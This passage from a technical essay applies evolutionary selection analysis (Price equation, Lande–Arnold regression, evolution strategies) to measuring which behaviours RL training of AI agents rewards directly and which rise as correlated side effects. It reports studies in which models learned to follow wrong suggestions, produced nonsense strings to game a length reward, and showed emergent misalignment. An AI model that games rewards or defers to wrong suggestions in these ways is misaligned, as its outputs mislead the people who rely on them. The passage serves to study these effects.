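The covariance term comes from the changing frequencies. Regressing w on the parameters turns this covariance into Mf, where M is the covariance matrix of the parameters and f holds the partial regression slopes. This is S = Pβ again, with parameters in place of traits. The expectation term comes from changes in the vectors and becomes b, and Frank then adds ξ. As he lets the population contract towards a single vector, the regression slopes converge to an ordinary gradient.

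The metric carries over less directly in this contraction. As the vectors bunch together, their covariance matrix shrinks to zero, and Frank replaces it with whatever scaling the algorithm uses. For plain gradient ascent, that is M = ηI, where I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Frank presents the law as a way of partitioning change, not as an empirical hypothesis. Grimmer (2026) objects in *Direct From Darwin* that the law is therefore taxonomic, in that it sorts an algorithm's parts under evolutionary headings without showing that any evolutionary process would produce the algorithm.

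Grimmer describes such a process for asexual organisms whose genotypes are lists of continuous numbers. If the genotypes in a population are close together, and the numbers are uncorrelated and have the same variance, σ², selection moves the mean genotype by approximately σ² times the gradient of log fitness. This is a plain gradient step with the variance as the step size.

K has a biological interpretation. In *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, Vanchurin (2026) writes the covariance of traits as the covariance of genotypes multiplied on both sides by the effects of genotype on traits. This formula holds where those effects are roughly linear. If A contains the effects and the genotypes have covariance ηI, the trait covariance is A(ηI)Aᵀ = ηK. So a plain gradient step changes behaviours as selection would in an imaginary population of copies scattered evenly around the current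 policy. Ordinary training creates no such copies, so the match is only between formulas.

### What the optimiser adds

An *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and few large models use the plain one. Multiplying Frank's law by A, and again assuming that the return depends only on the measured behaviours, gives

Δz = AMAᵀβ + Ab + Aξ.

The optimiser has replaced ηK with AMAᵀ. The table follows Frank's decomposition of some common updates. Here m_{t−1} is a running average of past gradients, u is the weight the average gives to past gradients, v_t is a running average of squared gradients, λ sets the strength of weight decay, and c is a small constant.

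| Update | Metric, M | Bias, b |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ηI | none |
| Momentum | η(1 − u)I | ηu m_{t−1} |
| Weight decay | ηI | −ηλθ |
| Adam | η/(√v_t + c) for each parameter | M m_{t−1} × u/(1 − u) |

Adam, a widely used optimiser, takes smaller steps along parameters whose recent gradients have been large or noisy. This can weaken or strengthen hitchhiking. If Adam cuts the step for the shared parameter to a quarter in the earlier three-parameter agent and leaves the other steps unchanged, the self-coupling of testing falls from 10 to 3.25 and its coupling with commenting falls from 6 to 1.5. When only testing is rewarded, commenting then rises by 0.46 for each unit of testing, down from 0.6.

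The optimiser can even reverse the direction of a correlated response. For example, a fourth parameter that raises testing and lowers commenting could contribute −2 to their coupling. With plain gradient steps the coupling is then 6 − 2 = 4, so rewarding testing makes comments longer. If Adam again cuts only the first parameter's step to a quarter, the coupling is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so rewarding testing makes comments shorter. Explaining a real training run therefore requires AMAᵀ for the optimiser that was used, because K alone could give the wrong sign.

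Adam also makes coupling harder to separate from selection. At given parameters, K depends only on the network and the behaviours, whereas Adam's metric also depends on recent gradients, and so on what was rewarded. In Grimmer's framework, the metric represents variance that already exists when selection acts, so it cannot depend on the current gradient. Adam violates this by including the current gradient in v_t. Grimmer fixes this by using the running average from one step earlier. The metric would still depend on past rewards, much as a population's genetic covariances depend on past selection.

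The *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities, whatever the parameters do. Its metric is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive those probabilities are to each parameter. For the policy with the single weight w, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), so the self-coupling becomes

p(1 − p) × 1/[p(1 − p)] × p(1 − p) = p(1 − p).

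Only one of the two factors remains, and it equals the variance of a yes-or-no trait in a population. In this simple case, rare behaviours can change as readily under the natural gradient as under natural selection.

Vanchurin places these optimisers on one scale, according to how strongly the metric depends on noise in the gradient. Plain stochastic gradient descent does not adjust for the noise, natural gradient divides the gradient by the noise covariance, and Adam divides it by roughly the square root of that covariance. Vanchurin suggests that biological evolution also sits somewhere on this scale, but no one has directly measured the relevant noise covariance in any organism, so evolution's position is unknown.

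### Change without current selection

The terms Ab and Aξ change behaviours in ways that are neither direct selection nor a correlated response to the current reward. Momentum is the mildest case. If the company stopped rewarding anything, the gradient would vanish at once, but momentum would keep moving the behaviours in the direction of the old average. With u = 0.9, this effect halves about every seven steps. Over thousands of steps, momentum is mostly delayed selection, and an investigator could assign it to earlier values of β. Grimmer applies a stricter standard, fidelity to evolution. A population on a flat fitness landscape can move only by random drift, so Grimmer replaces Adam's momentum with a term that amplifies a current gradient but does nothing without one.

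Weight decay, by contrast, doesn't average out, because it pulls every parameter towards zero at every step, whatever the reward. It changes the behaviours by −ηλAθ. A behaviour that the larger parameters were suppressing could increase for this reason alone, in which case it would be neither targeted nor, strictly, a hitchhiker.

Noise also moves coupled behaviours together. If ξ has variance s² for every parameter and is uncorrelated across parameters, the changes it causes in the behaviours have covariance s²K. Testing and commenting could therefore both drift upwards in a run whose reward depended on neither. A joint rise is evidence of coupling but doesn't by itself show that either behaviour was rewarded.

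### A population of outputs

A trained policy does contain one real population, namely the outputs it might produce. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation to this population instead of to parameter vectors. Let s be the amount of a trait in a prompt and its output, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, changes by

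ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs).

The covariance is the selection term. The expectation is the transmission term, which accounts for changes in a given output's score as the network changes. The transmission term is zero for traits of the text itself, because a flattering answer, for example, is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can matter for internal traits, such as how strongly the network represents some concept, because training may alter the representation.

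This selection term is the total change in the behaviour, combining the direct effect, the correlated response, momentum and noise, so it is not the counterpart of β, nor quite of S. The weight ω records which outputs became more likely for any reason, not which ones earned reward. A small parameter change Δθ alters ω by the gradient of the output's log-probability times Δθ, and the covariance of that gradient with s is the gradient of T. For a small step, Cov(ω, s) is therefore approximately the trait's gradient times Δθ, which is one entry of AΔθ.

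Soubki and colleagues first test the equation on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. They train it with GRPO, which compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. The reward depends on a hidden quality of each action. A second trait has no effect on the reward but is correlated with quality across actions. Training raises this trait when the correlation is positive and lowers it when the correlation is negative, so the trait changes because of its correlation with quality.

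The table also shows how little coupling requires. Suppose every action has its own adjustable score, and let π_a be the probability of action a, s_a its trait value and q_a its quality. For one prompt, the coupling between the average trait and the average quality works out as

Σ_a π_a²(s_a − s̄)(q_a − q̄).

Each action has its own score here, but the coupling is still positive if likely actions tend to have both the trait and high quality, because it only requires the two properties to occur together in the same outputs. In a large network, shared parameters also spread the effect to outputs that training never sampled.

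In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt included another person's suggestion, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Across conditions, the suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The estimated selection terms added up to nearly the measured change. Because the equation is an identity for traits of this kind, the match shows that its terms can be estimated accurately from samples, but it is not evidence about why the models came to follow suggestions more often.

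Soubki and colleagues count a trait as a hitchhiker if the reward function does not explicitly target it. Their definition is broader than the one used here, which counts a behaviour as targeted if increasing it raises the return, whether or not the reward function has an explicit term for it. Running tests would be a hitchhiker under their definition even if it directly helped the agent to pass.

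Their arithmetic experiment shows why this matters. Suppose the model would otherwise guess, with a 25% chance of a correct answer. Following a right suggestion raises that chance to 100%, and following a wrong one lowers it to zero. If half of the suggestions are right, β is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for following right suggestions and 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125 for following wrong ones. If the model can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones, both habits have the same gradient, so every entry of K is equal. Each habit then changes in proportion to 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25. Following suggestions in general is targeted, and following wrong ones increases as a correlated response despite direct selection against it, like the width of the finches' beaks. Whether a behaviour counts as targeted or as a correlated response therefore depends on which behaviours the investigator separates.

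### Where the likeness fails

The most obvious difference is that ordinary training updates one parameter vector, while selection acts on a population. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that stochastic gradient descent is still a form of cumulative selection, with the network as the entity and random batches of data as the source of variation. It considers the objection that this variation isn't random because the gradient steers it, and accepts that the process is not natural selection. Whether training counts as selection doesn't affect the split into direct and correlated change, because the algebra requires only the step that training actually took.

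The missing population matters more for the regression. Biologists can measure S and P because individuals differ, and they estimate G from how relatives resemble one another. A single policy has a coupling matrix, which can be computed from its derivatives, but it has no variation in traits or fitness, so a regression can't be run. An investigator has to create a population, for example by making small random changes to copies of the policy.

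Training also lacks recombination, because ordinary training doesn't mix the parameters of different policies. Recombination can separate a hitchhiking trait from the favoured one when the two are merely linked. Asexual reproduction, which Grimmer's derivation assumes, is the better comparison, because offspring inherit the whole genome apart from mutations. In training, two behaviours become uncoupled only if their gradients come to point in different directions, or if the optimiser weights the parameters differently.

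Their gradients do change, and K with them, because every step moves the parameters on which both depend. G changes too, but because selection uses up variation as the fittest variants crowd out the rest. In Vanchurin's equations, the covariance shrinks in directions where fitness curves downwards, as it does around a peak, while noise replenishes it. A policy has no such variation to use up. Its coupling changes because the behaviours respond differently to the parameters at the new position, and it can grow as easily as shrink. In the one-weight policy, the self-coupling rises about 60,000-fold as p goes from one in a thousand to one half, then falls again as p approaches 1. The equation Δz = ηKβ therefore holds for one small step, and explaining a whole run requires tracking how K changes.

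## What does the regression show on perturbed copies of one policy?

An investigator makes a population of perturbed copies in three steps, starting from a *checkpoint*, the parameters θ as saved at some point in training.

1. Make n copies of the checkpoint and add a small random number to every parameter of each. The parameters of copy i become θ + σε_i, where ε_i is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise.
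2. Run every copy on the same tasks. Record its average return and its score on each behaviour.
3. Regress return on all the behaviours together.

All the copies have to do the same tasks, because a copy that happened to draw easy ones might both score well and write shorter comments. The copies are not trained, and they are not used again after the measurements. They correspond to Lande and Arnold's bugs, individuals that differ a little and are measured once.

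### The meaning of the slopes

When σ is small, the derivatives from the previous section predict the result. A copy's behaviours differ from the parent's by about σAε_i, where the rows of A are the behaviours' gradients. Its return differs by about σ∇J·ε_i. The entries of ε_i are independent and have variance 1, so across many copies

P = σ²AAᵀ = σ²K

S = σ²A∇J.

S again uses the raw return, not relative fitness. A plain gradient step changes the behaviours by ηA∇J, which is S multiplied by η/σ². So if a behaviour tends to be higher in copies with higher return, the next plain step will raise it. This holds even if the investigator hasn't measured everything that affects the return.

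For the selection gradients, the noise size cancels:

β = P⁻¹S = K⁻¹A∇J.

This expression has a geometric meaning. Suppose we want to nudge the parameters so that behaviour j rises by one unit and the other measured behaviours stay where they are. With billions of parameters and a handful of behaviours, countless nudges would do. The smallest, in the sense of having the smallest sum of squared changes, is

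δ_j = AᵀK⁻¹e_j,

where e_j has a one in position j and zeros elsewhere. It does the job, because Aδ_j = KK⁻¹e_j = e_j. Any other nudge that does the job equals δ_j plus a change that leaves all the measured behaviours alone. That extra part is at right angles to δ_j, so it can only make the nudge longer. The slope of the return along δ_j is ∇J·δ_j, which works out as exactly β_j.

"With the other behaviours held fixed" therefore has a precise but narrow meaning here. β_j gives the effect on return of raising behaviour j by the smallest parameter change that keeps the other measured behaviours fixed. A different change could lengthen the comments equally but also alter unmeasured behaviours, and so have a quite different effect on return. Even the smallest change can alter unmeasured behaviours, which is how an omitted behaviour biases the slope.

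### Testing and commenting

Take the coding agent again, with invented numbers. Let testing be the first behaviour and commenting the second, and let

K = [[4, 3], [3, 9]].

If we measure parameter changes in units of σ, then P = K. The correlation between the behaviours across the copies is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. Suppose that testing raises the return and comments make no difference to it, so that β = (0.5, 0). Then

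S = Kβ = (4 × 0.5, 3 × 0.5) = (2, 1.5).

The next step raises both behaviours, in the ratio 2 to 1.5, and the whole rise in comments is a correlated response.

An analyst who measured only comments would divide their covariance with return by their variance, get 1.5/9 = 0.17, and conclude that comments pay. The geometry shows where the 0.17 comes from. With no constraint on testing, the smallest nudge that lengthens comments by one unit also raises testing by 3/9, a third of a unit, and a third of a unit of testing is worth 0.17. The smallest nudge that keeps testing fixed is about 15% longer, and the return doesn't change along it. The joint regression finds this:

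β_testing = (9 × 2 − 3 × 1.5)/27 = 0.5

β_commenting = (4 × 1.5 − 3 × 2)/27 = 0,

where 27 is 4 × 9 − 3².

Now suppose comments slightly reduce the reward, perhaps because they use up the agent's limited output, so that β = (0.5, −0.1). The changes become (1.7, 0.6), so comments still rise even though each extra unit lowers the return by 0.1. The regression on comments alone would give 0.6/9 = 0.07, which has the wrong sign. Comments would stop rising only if each unit lowered the return by more than 0.17. A developer who adds a length penalty smaller than that will see comments grow more slowly and may wrongly infer that comments still increase the reward.

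### Evolution strategies

Some researchers already train networks by this kind of sampling, under the name of *evolution strategies* (ES). Each update draws N noise vectors, runs the N perturbed copies, and moves the parent by

Δθ = (α/N) Σ Z_i ε_i,

where α is a step size and Z_i is copy i's reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation of the copies' rewards. The sum is the sample covariance between reward and the noise in each parameter. ES thus computes a selection differential with parameters in the place of behaviours. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, traces the estimator to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams, which treats the parameters as draws from a normal distribution and asks how the average return changes as the centre of that distribution moves. The link to gradient training also holds for a cruder procedure. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues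 (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove that training by random mutation, with acceptance depending on the result, follows gradient descent on average when the mutations are small.

Multiplying the ES update by A gives the resulting change in behaviours, which to first order is a constant times the sample covariance between reward and behaviour across the copies. S from the N copies therefore gives the actual effect of the next ES step, including chance, whereas in ordinary training S from perturbed copies only estimates the next step's effect. With 30 copies, two unrelated measurements typically show a chance correlation of about 0.18, so comments can rise in one update because the best few copies happened to be wordy. This resembles a gene spreading because the family carrying it happened to do well, and it should mostly average out over many updates.

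For years researchers used evolution strategies (ES) only on networks of up to a few million parameters, often with 10,000 or more copies per update. Then Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the parameters of language models as large as 8 billion parameters, using 30 copies per update. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. ES raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 31.2% to 66.8%. The best reinforcement learning method they compared reached 55.1% after the same number of training samples, even though they tuned that method's settings separately and kept the ES settings fixed.

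Others have since used the method. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compares how often models trained by ES and by reinforcement learning solve a maths problem in at least one of several attempts. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) gives every generated answer its own perturbation, which allows far more copies per update than the hundred or so in some earlier work.

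The success of ES shows that differences in return among copies of a very large model carry usable information about the gradient. This is encouraging for the regression, but it doesn't show that 30 copies are enough to measure β. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that with 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, each unit of movement along the gradient comes with about 15,000 units of movement in irrelevant directions. Training still works because the irrelevant movement does surprisingly little harm. The regression's task is easier in that it estimates only a few slopes instead of a direction across billions of parameters, but unlike a training update, it needs each estimate to be accurate.

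### How much noise?

If σ is too small, measurement error in the returns hides the differences between copies. If it is too large, linear approximations fail. *Exploring the holographic entropy cone via reinforcement learning* (2026) shows both failures in a physics problem where the exact gradient is known. It regresses reward on perturbations of the vector that defines a search problem, rather than perturbations of a policy's parameters. With perturbations of up to 0.02, the estimated direction had a cosine similarity of over 0.99 with the exact gradient, but below 0.005, noise degraded the estimate.

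Dailey and colleagues took checkpoints of Qwen 2.5 7B from ES training on Countdown and on 4×4 Sudoku, and made 300 copies of each at nine noise sizes, with σ from 0.0001 to 0.002. Every copy attempted the same 800 problems. Before training, the average copy did about as well as its parent, and the spread between copies grew roughly in proportion to σ, as a straight-line relationship predicts. After 100 updates, noise clearly lowered the average reward. After 500, Sudoku copies at σ = 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the parent. The paradox in the paper's title is that an update tended to improve the parent even if all the copies used to compute it were worse than the parent.

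Noise that damages every copy equally does not harm the regression, because the intercept absorbs the shared loss. In a space with many dimensions d, random noise vectors all have nearly the same length, so if the return curved downwards equally in every direction, each copy would lose nearly the same amount. With 7 billion parameters, the average loss would be √(d/2), or about 59,000, times its standard deviation between copies. Real curvature differs between directions, so some of the loss becomes scatter. To see whether the useful signal survives, Dailey and colleagues compared the rewards of the same 300 noise directions at different noise sizes. The correlations were mostly positive, though weaker between sizes that were further apart.

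They also derive a best noise size for ES:

σ* = (2σ_ξ²/tr[Q²])^{1/4},

where σ_ξ is the standard deviation of the noise in a measured return, Q is the matrix of the return's curvature, and tr[Q²] is the sum of the squares of Q's entries. The same σ* gives the smallest standard error for β, by a derivation added here. Let r be the part of the return's gradient that acts through unmeasured behaviours. If the measured behaviours respond linearly to the noise, the residual variance is

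σ²|r|² + ½σ⁴tr[Q²] + σ_ξ²,

and the variance of the behaviours grows as σ². The squared standard error is therefore proportional to |r|² + ½σ²tr[Q²] + σ_ξ²/σ². The last two terms are the quantity that Dailey and colleagues minimise. Cutting σ_ξ to a quarter, for example by running each copy on more tasks, halves the best σ and brings the copies closer to the policy under study.

Repeating the same task more times won't remove all of this noise. The copies in these experiments always chose the most probable next token (*greedy decoding*), so their answers contained no randomness, but accuracy still jumped up and down over distances much shorter than the perturbations. Also, if training samples tokens at random, the greedy policy is not quite the one that training rewards.

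Behaviours, like returns, can respond nonlinearly to perturbation, and this is more worrying. If heavy damage makes a copy both stop running tests and fail its tasks, testing and return will vary together among the worst-damaged copies, whatever the slope at the parent. One remedy is to run copies in mirrored pairs, θ + σε and θ − σε, and regress half the difference in return on half the differences in behaviour, so that damage equal in both directions cancels. Each pair takes two evaluations, but the half-difference has half the evaluation-noise variance, so for the same number of evaluations this noise adds no more error to the estimate than it would without pairing. The scatter from unmeasured behaviours is not halved, so its contribution to the estimate's variance doubles. Repeating the regression with σ halved is a useful check, because β should barely change.

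The right noise size will vary between policies. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added increasingly severe noise to the convolutional weights of trained game-playing agents. Agents trained with two policy-gradient methods generally kept more of their score than the others, with some exceptions.

### Matching the copies to the training run

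Equal noise in every parameter corresponds to plain gradient steps. For an optimiser with metric M, the noise covariance should be proportional to M. The trait covariance is then proportional to AMAᵀ, and S is proportional to AM∇J, the trait change that the optimiser's step would produce without momentum and weight decay. For Adam, each parameter's noise variance should be proportional to 1/(√v_t + c).

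Shaping the noise can also make the estimates more precise. In the three-parameter agent of the previous section, testing and commenting have a correlation of 0.85 across copies when every parameter gets equal noise. If Adam cuts the shared parameter's step to a quarter, noise shaped to match lowers the correlation to 0.59, which makes the two behaviours easier to tell apart.

If the return depends only on the measured behaviours, the slopes β are the same for both shapes of noise. If it also depends on something else, the slopes can differ, because the "smallest" nudge is now the smallest in the optimiser's units. A clear disagreement between the two regressions therefore suggests that an important behaviour was not measured, provided the noise is small enough for straight lines to fit.

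The fitness variable has to match as well. Training often maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, where a measure called the KL divergence records how far the output probabilities have moved. Regression is linear in the fitness variable, so

β_objective = β_reward − λβ_divergence,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that comments have no effect on reward but that each unit adds 0.5 to the divergence, and that λ is 0.1. The slope is then zero for reward and −0.05 for the full objective. To predict the next step, an investigator needs the full objective. To learn whether the grader favoured comments, reward alone is the right variable. It makes sense to report both, since the measurements are the same. (At the very start of training the penalty has no slope, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero.)

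This penalty can have large effects on behaviour. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to answer concisely, with a reward that depended only on the length of the answer. With GRPO and a weak penalty or none, some runs produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. ES runs produced no such strings even without a penalty. They hypothesise that this is because ES rewards a whole neighbourhood of parameters, so a trick that works only at one exact setting gets little reward. Their evidence comes from one task on one model, with four runs per setting. If they are right, a regression on copies with large σ would underestimate the reward from a fragile trick that ordinary training can exploit.

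### Derivatives instead of copies

The formula β = K⁻¹A∇J contains only gradients, and *automatic differentiation*, the software technique that computes derivatives through a network, can supply them without any copies. Call the score of a whole episode on behaviour j b_j. The gradient of the average behaviour is then

∇z_j = E[b_j ∇log π],

where π is the probability that the policy assigns to the actions it took in the episode. This is the usual formula for the gradient of the return, with the behaviour's score in place of the reward. With k behaviours, an investigator estimates k + 1 gradients and takes their inner products. This is usually much cheaper than running thousands of copies. It also describes the policy itself, where copies describe an average over its surroundings.

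Sampling error also biases K. Each estimated gradient has an error in every one of its billions of entries, and the inner product of an estimate with itself adds up the squares of those errors, so the diagonal of K is too large. Estimates from the same episodes also share errors, which biases the off-diagonal entries. The solution is to estimate every gradient twice, from separate sets of episodes, and to take inner products only across the two sets. The errors are then independent and cancel on average.

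Copies are more convenient for behaviours that involve several separate outputs, such as whether the agent's summary agrees with a later answer about the same work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains by ES for this reason. Its reward compares a model's answer to a question with its answer to a second question about its own knowledge, and the paper says that standard backpropagation cannot compute a gradient across the two contexts. That seems too strong, since the formula above still works if it credits both outputs, but with copies one only has to score what each copy does.

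### How many copies?

The standard error of a slope is approximately

SE(β_j) = s / √(n P_jj (1 − R_j²)),

where s is the standard deviation of the residuals and R_j² is the share of behaviour j's variance that the other measured behaviours predict. The factor 1/(1 − R_j²) is the *variance inflation factor*, the price of separating a behaviour from its companions.

For comments in the example, the variance is 9 and the correlation with testing is 0.5, so R² is 0.25. Let s be 2, which means that the behaviours explain a fifth of the variance in return when β = (0.5, 0). A standard error of 0.01 then requires

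n = 2² / (0.01² × 9 × 0.75) ≈ 5,900 copies.

With a correlation of 0.9 the number would be about 23,000, and with 0.99 about 223,000.

Field biologists work with far fewer individuals. Hersch and Phillips (2004), in *Power and Potential Bias in Field Studies of Natural Selection*, found that most of the studies they reviewed were too small to reliably detect the selection those studies reported, and recommended using at least several hundred individuals. They were worried about missing real effects. A small, noisy study also makes it easier to claim hitchhiking, because it is more likely to produce a slope that looks like zero.

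The leg-length gradient of the Soay lambs was an example. The lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak slopes and often sets them exactly to zero, would not help establish hitchhiking. A zero slope from the lasso means that the variable adds little to prediction, and Morrissey (2014, *In search of the best methods for multivariate selection analysis*) considers the usual standard errors and p-values meaningless for lasso estimates.

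A hitchhiker claim needs an *equivalence test*. Before seeing the data, the investigator sets a bound b below which a slope would be too small to matter. The test succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for β_j lies entirely between −b and b, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. A behaviour that rose even though it lowers the return is also a hitchhiker, so only the upper limit is needed to identify hitchhikers. The lower limit separates harmless hitchhikers from those that lower the return.

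The bound should depend on the question being asked. In the example, coupling to testing contributes 1.5 to the rise in comments and the direct effect contributes 9β. The table shows the largest direct contribution, positive or negative, that would still fit the data if the estimated slope were exactly zero.

| Copies | Standard error | 90% interval | Direct contribution not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
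| 30 | 0.14 | ±0.23 | up to 2.1 |
| 300 | 0.044 | ±0.073 | up to 0.66 |
| 5,900 | 0.010 | ±0.016 | up to 0.15 |
| 18,300 | 0.0057 | ±0.0094 | up to 0.08 |

With 30 copies, an estimated slope of zero would be compatible with a direct effect larger than the correlated response. With 5,900 copies, a test with a bound of 0.03, which allows a direct contribution of up to 0.27, would pass about 82% of the time if comments had no effect. Limiting the direct contribution to a tenth of the correlated one lowers the bound to 0.017. With 5,900 copies, the test would then almost never pass, because the estimate would have to be nearly zero. An 80% chance of passing would take about 18,300 copies.

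Running thousands of copies is practical when each episode is one short answer, but takes much more compute when each is an hour of software repair. Spreading a fixed number of episodes over more copies would reduce the error from variation in returns, but a behaviour measured on only two or three episodes is very noisy, which pulls its slope towards zero. For a model trained by ES, much of the data may already exist. Two hundred updates with 30 copies each produce 6,000 copies with recorded rewards, and an investigator who kept their outputs could score the behaviours afterwards and compare copies within each update. The slope would then be an average over the 200 updates.

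### The nearest published studies

No published study seems to have regressed return on measured behaviours across perturbed copies of a gradient-trained policy. *Provably Robust Blackbox Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a related method. It perturbs copies of a policy and regresses the change in reward on the parameter perturbations, using methods including ridge regression and the lasso. This gives a slope for every parameter, and together the slopes estimate ∇J, which is used to train the policy. Calculating the selection gradients β from ∇J would also require the gradients of the behaviours with respect to the parameters.

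Researchers in evolutionary robotics have applied the full Lande–Arnold regression to robots' bodies. In *Testing biological hypotheses with embodied robots*, Roberts and colleagues (2014) evolved robots modelled on early jawless fishes to test whether vertebrae were an adaptation for feeding and fleeing. The study covered three traits over ten generations, with populations of 18 robots (three clones of each of six genotypes). *Morphological Evolution*, from a partly overlapping group of laboratories, extends the analysis to simulated robots with 2 to 16 segments, over thousands of generations. Fitness was the distance a robot travelled, and the traits described its body, sensors and wiring. The main targets of selection changed from generation to generation, and the measured traits explained only part of the variation in fitness.

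Those robots formed populations that mutated and reproduced, so the researchers didn't need to create variation themselves. Dailey and colleagues did create it, by adding Gaussian noise to copies of a checkpoint, and they recorded each copy's reward on a common set of problems. The only thing missing is a measure of the copies' behaviour. If the team kept the copies' answers, someone could score them for length or for how often the model checks its working, and run the regression at each noise size. Three hundred copies would be too few to establish that a behaviour was a hitchhiker in a case like the coding example, but enough to estimate how strongly such behaviours vary together and how much of the return they explain. Both estimates are needed to plan a larger study.

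## What does the regression show across training seeds?

Researchers who train the same system several times, with the same reward, network and tasks but different seeds, already have a population of policies. They can regress final return on final behaviours across these runs, but the slopes don't mean the same thing as slopes from perturbed copies, because finished runs are a different kind of sample. Regressing across runs does look even more like field biology than using perturbed copies, since nobody has to create the variation.

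### Runs do not reproduce

The covariance of return and behaviour across seeds isn't the rate of any change, unlike the covariance across perturbed copies, which gives the direction of the next training step. No new run starts from one that ended with a high return, and no later update averages over the runs. If the high-scoring runs also produce long comments, the correlation describes only where the runs ended up.

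Selection among seeds happens when a developer trains several policies and uses one. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some robot policies learned to turn a peg by dropping it above its hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing, so the researchers added noise to each policy's actions and kept the seed that still succeeded most often. For a choice like this, S across seeds has its usual meaning, and a run's fitness is its chance of being chosen. The choice can favour behaviours that the training reward did not.

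Variation across training seeds comes from differences in initial parameters, data order and exploration, whereas variation among perturbed copies comes from noise added to one checkpoint. The copies vary together according to the coupling matrix K at that checkpoint. The finished runs took different paths through training, and K changed along each path.

The correlation across seeds can have the opposite sign to the coupling. Suppose a coding agent's return rises with the sum of its testing and careful reading until that sum reaches 10. Suppose also that K couples the two behaviours positively, so both rise in every run. Runs that started with more careful reading will reach 10 with less testing. All the runs finish with a sum of 10, so the correlation between the behaviours across seeds is −1.

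How much seeds differ also depends on the stage of training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of language models during their initial training. The predictions started out nearly uniform, converged sharply, diverged sharply and then, except in the smaller models, slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster. A covariance measured across seeds at one checkpoint may therefore not hold at another.

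### Progress as a common cause

Training runs of the same length don't all make the same progress. A run with one seed may reach a good solution early and refine it for the rest of training, while a run with another seed reaches the same solution near the end. The first run will have a higher return and show more of every behaviour that training tends to increase, including any that weren't rewarded themselves but came along with one that was.

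Biologists face this problem when animals differ in condition. Well-fed birds tend to breed early, and being well fed helps them raise young whenever they breed. Hadfield and Reed (2022), in *Directional selection and the evolution of breeding date in birds, revisited*, return to a 1988 model of this case by Price and colleagues. The model predicts that selection will appear to favour early breeding when researchers don't know how well fed the birds are. Biologists call an association *environmental covariance* when it arises because the environment affects both a trait and fitness. Kruuk, Merilä and Sheldon, in *When environmental variation short-circuits natural selection*, report that such covariances can frequently lead biologists to overestimate selection.

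Some invented numbers show how badly progress can mislead the regression. Let t be a run's progress, with variance 1 across seeds, and let the return equal t. Two behaviours each equal t plus independent noise of variance 0.25. Neither affects the return. Each behaviour then has a variance of 1.25 and a covariance of 1 with the return, and the covariance between the behaviours is also 1. The regression gives

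β₁ = β₂ = (1.25 × 1 − 1 × 1) / (1.25² − 1²) = 0.25 / 0.5625 = 0.44.

In the regression across training seeds, both behaviours appear to be targeted, and together they explain 89% of the variance in return. This result is misleading because both behaviours serve as noisy measures of progress. Extra seeds would make the estimates more precise without correcting them. Adding more behaviours of the same kind spreads the false credit without removing it, and with ten behaviours each slope is about 0.10.

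A more sophisticated analysis of the same data can't reveal the mistake either. Suppose instead that both behaviours raise the return, each with a slope of 0.44, and that the return also has independent noise of variance 0.11. If the behaviours have the same variances and covariance as before, and everything is normally distributed, the joint distribution of returns and behaviours is exactly the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires another measurement or an experiment.

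### Measuring progress

One remedy is to measure the common cause. Svensson describes studies that add an animal's condition to the regression as another trait, though biologists can't always measure it. For training runs, one could add a measure of progress to the regression or match runs that have progressed equally far. The training loss, the distance from the starting model, or the number of updates since the run first reached some modest return would be better measures than the total number of updates, which doesn't help if it is the same for every run.

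The measure has to be accurate. If an investigator could add t itself to the example, both false slopes would fall to zero. A measure with as much noise as the behaviours, a variance of 0.25, only lowers them from 0.44 to 0.31. Lowering them to 0.04 requires a noise variance of 0.01. Holding progress fixed will also hide part of the benefit of running tests if testing helps a run learn faster, because some of the run's progress is then an effect of testing.

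Training loss has served as a measure of progress in work on *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that this wider misalignment mostly increased as the loss on the narrow data fell. They then trained one model on the financial advice under several learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs in which the run with the lower loss was also the better aligned. The largest such difference was small, and it shrank as they tested the models on more questions. So much of what looks like a difference between training recipes may be a difference in how far each run got. (These runs learned from examples, so falling loss takes the place of rising return, and they differed in schedule, not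 only in seed.)

### Inherited values and levels of variation

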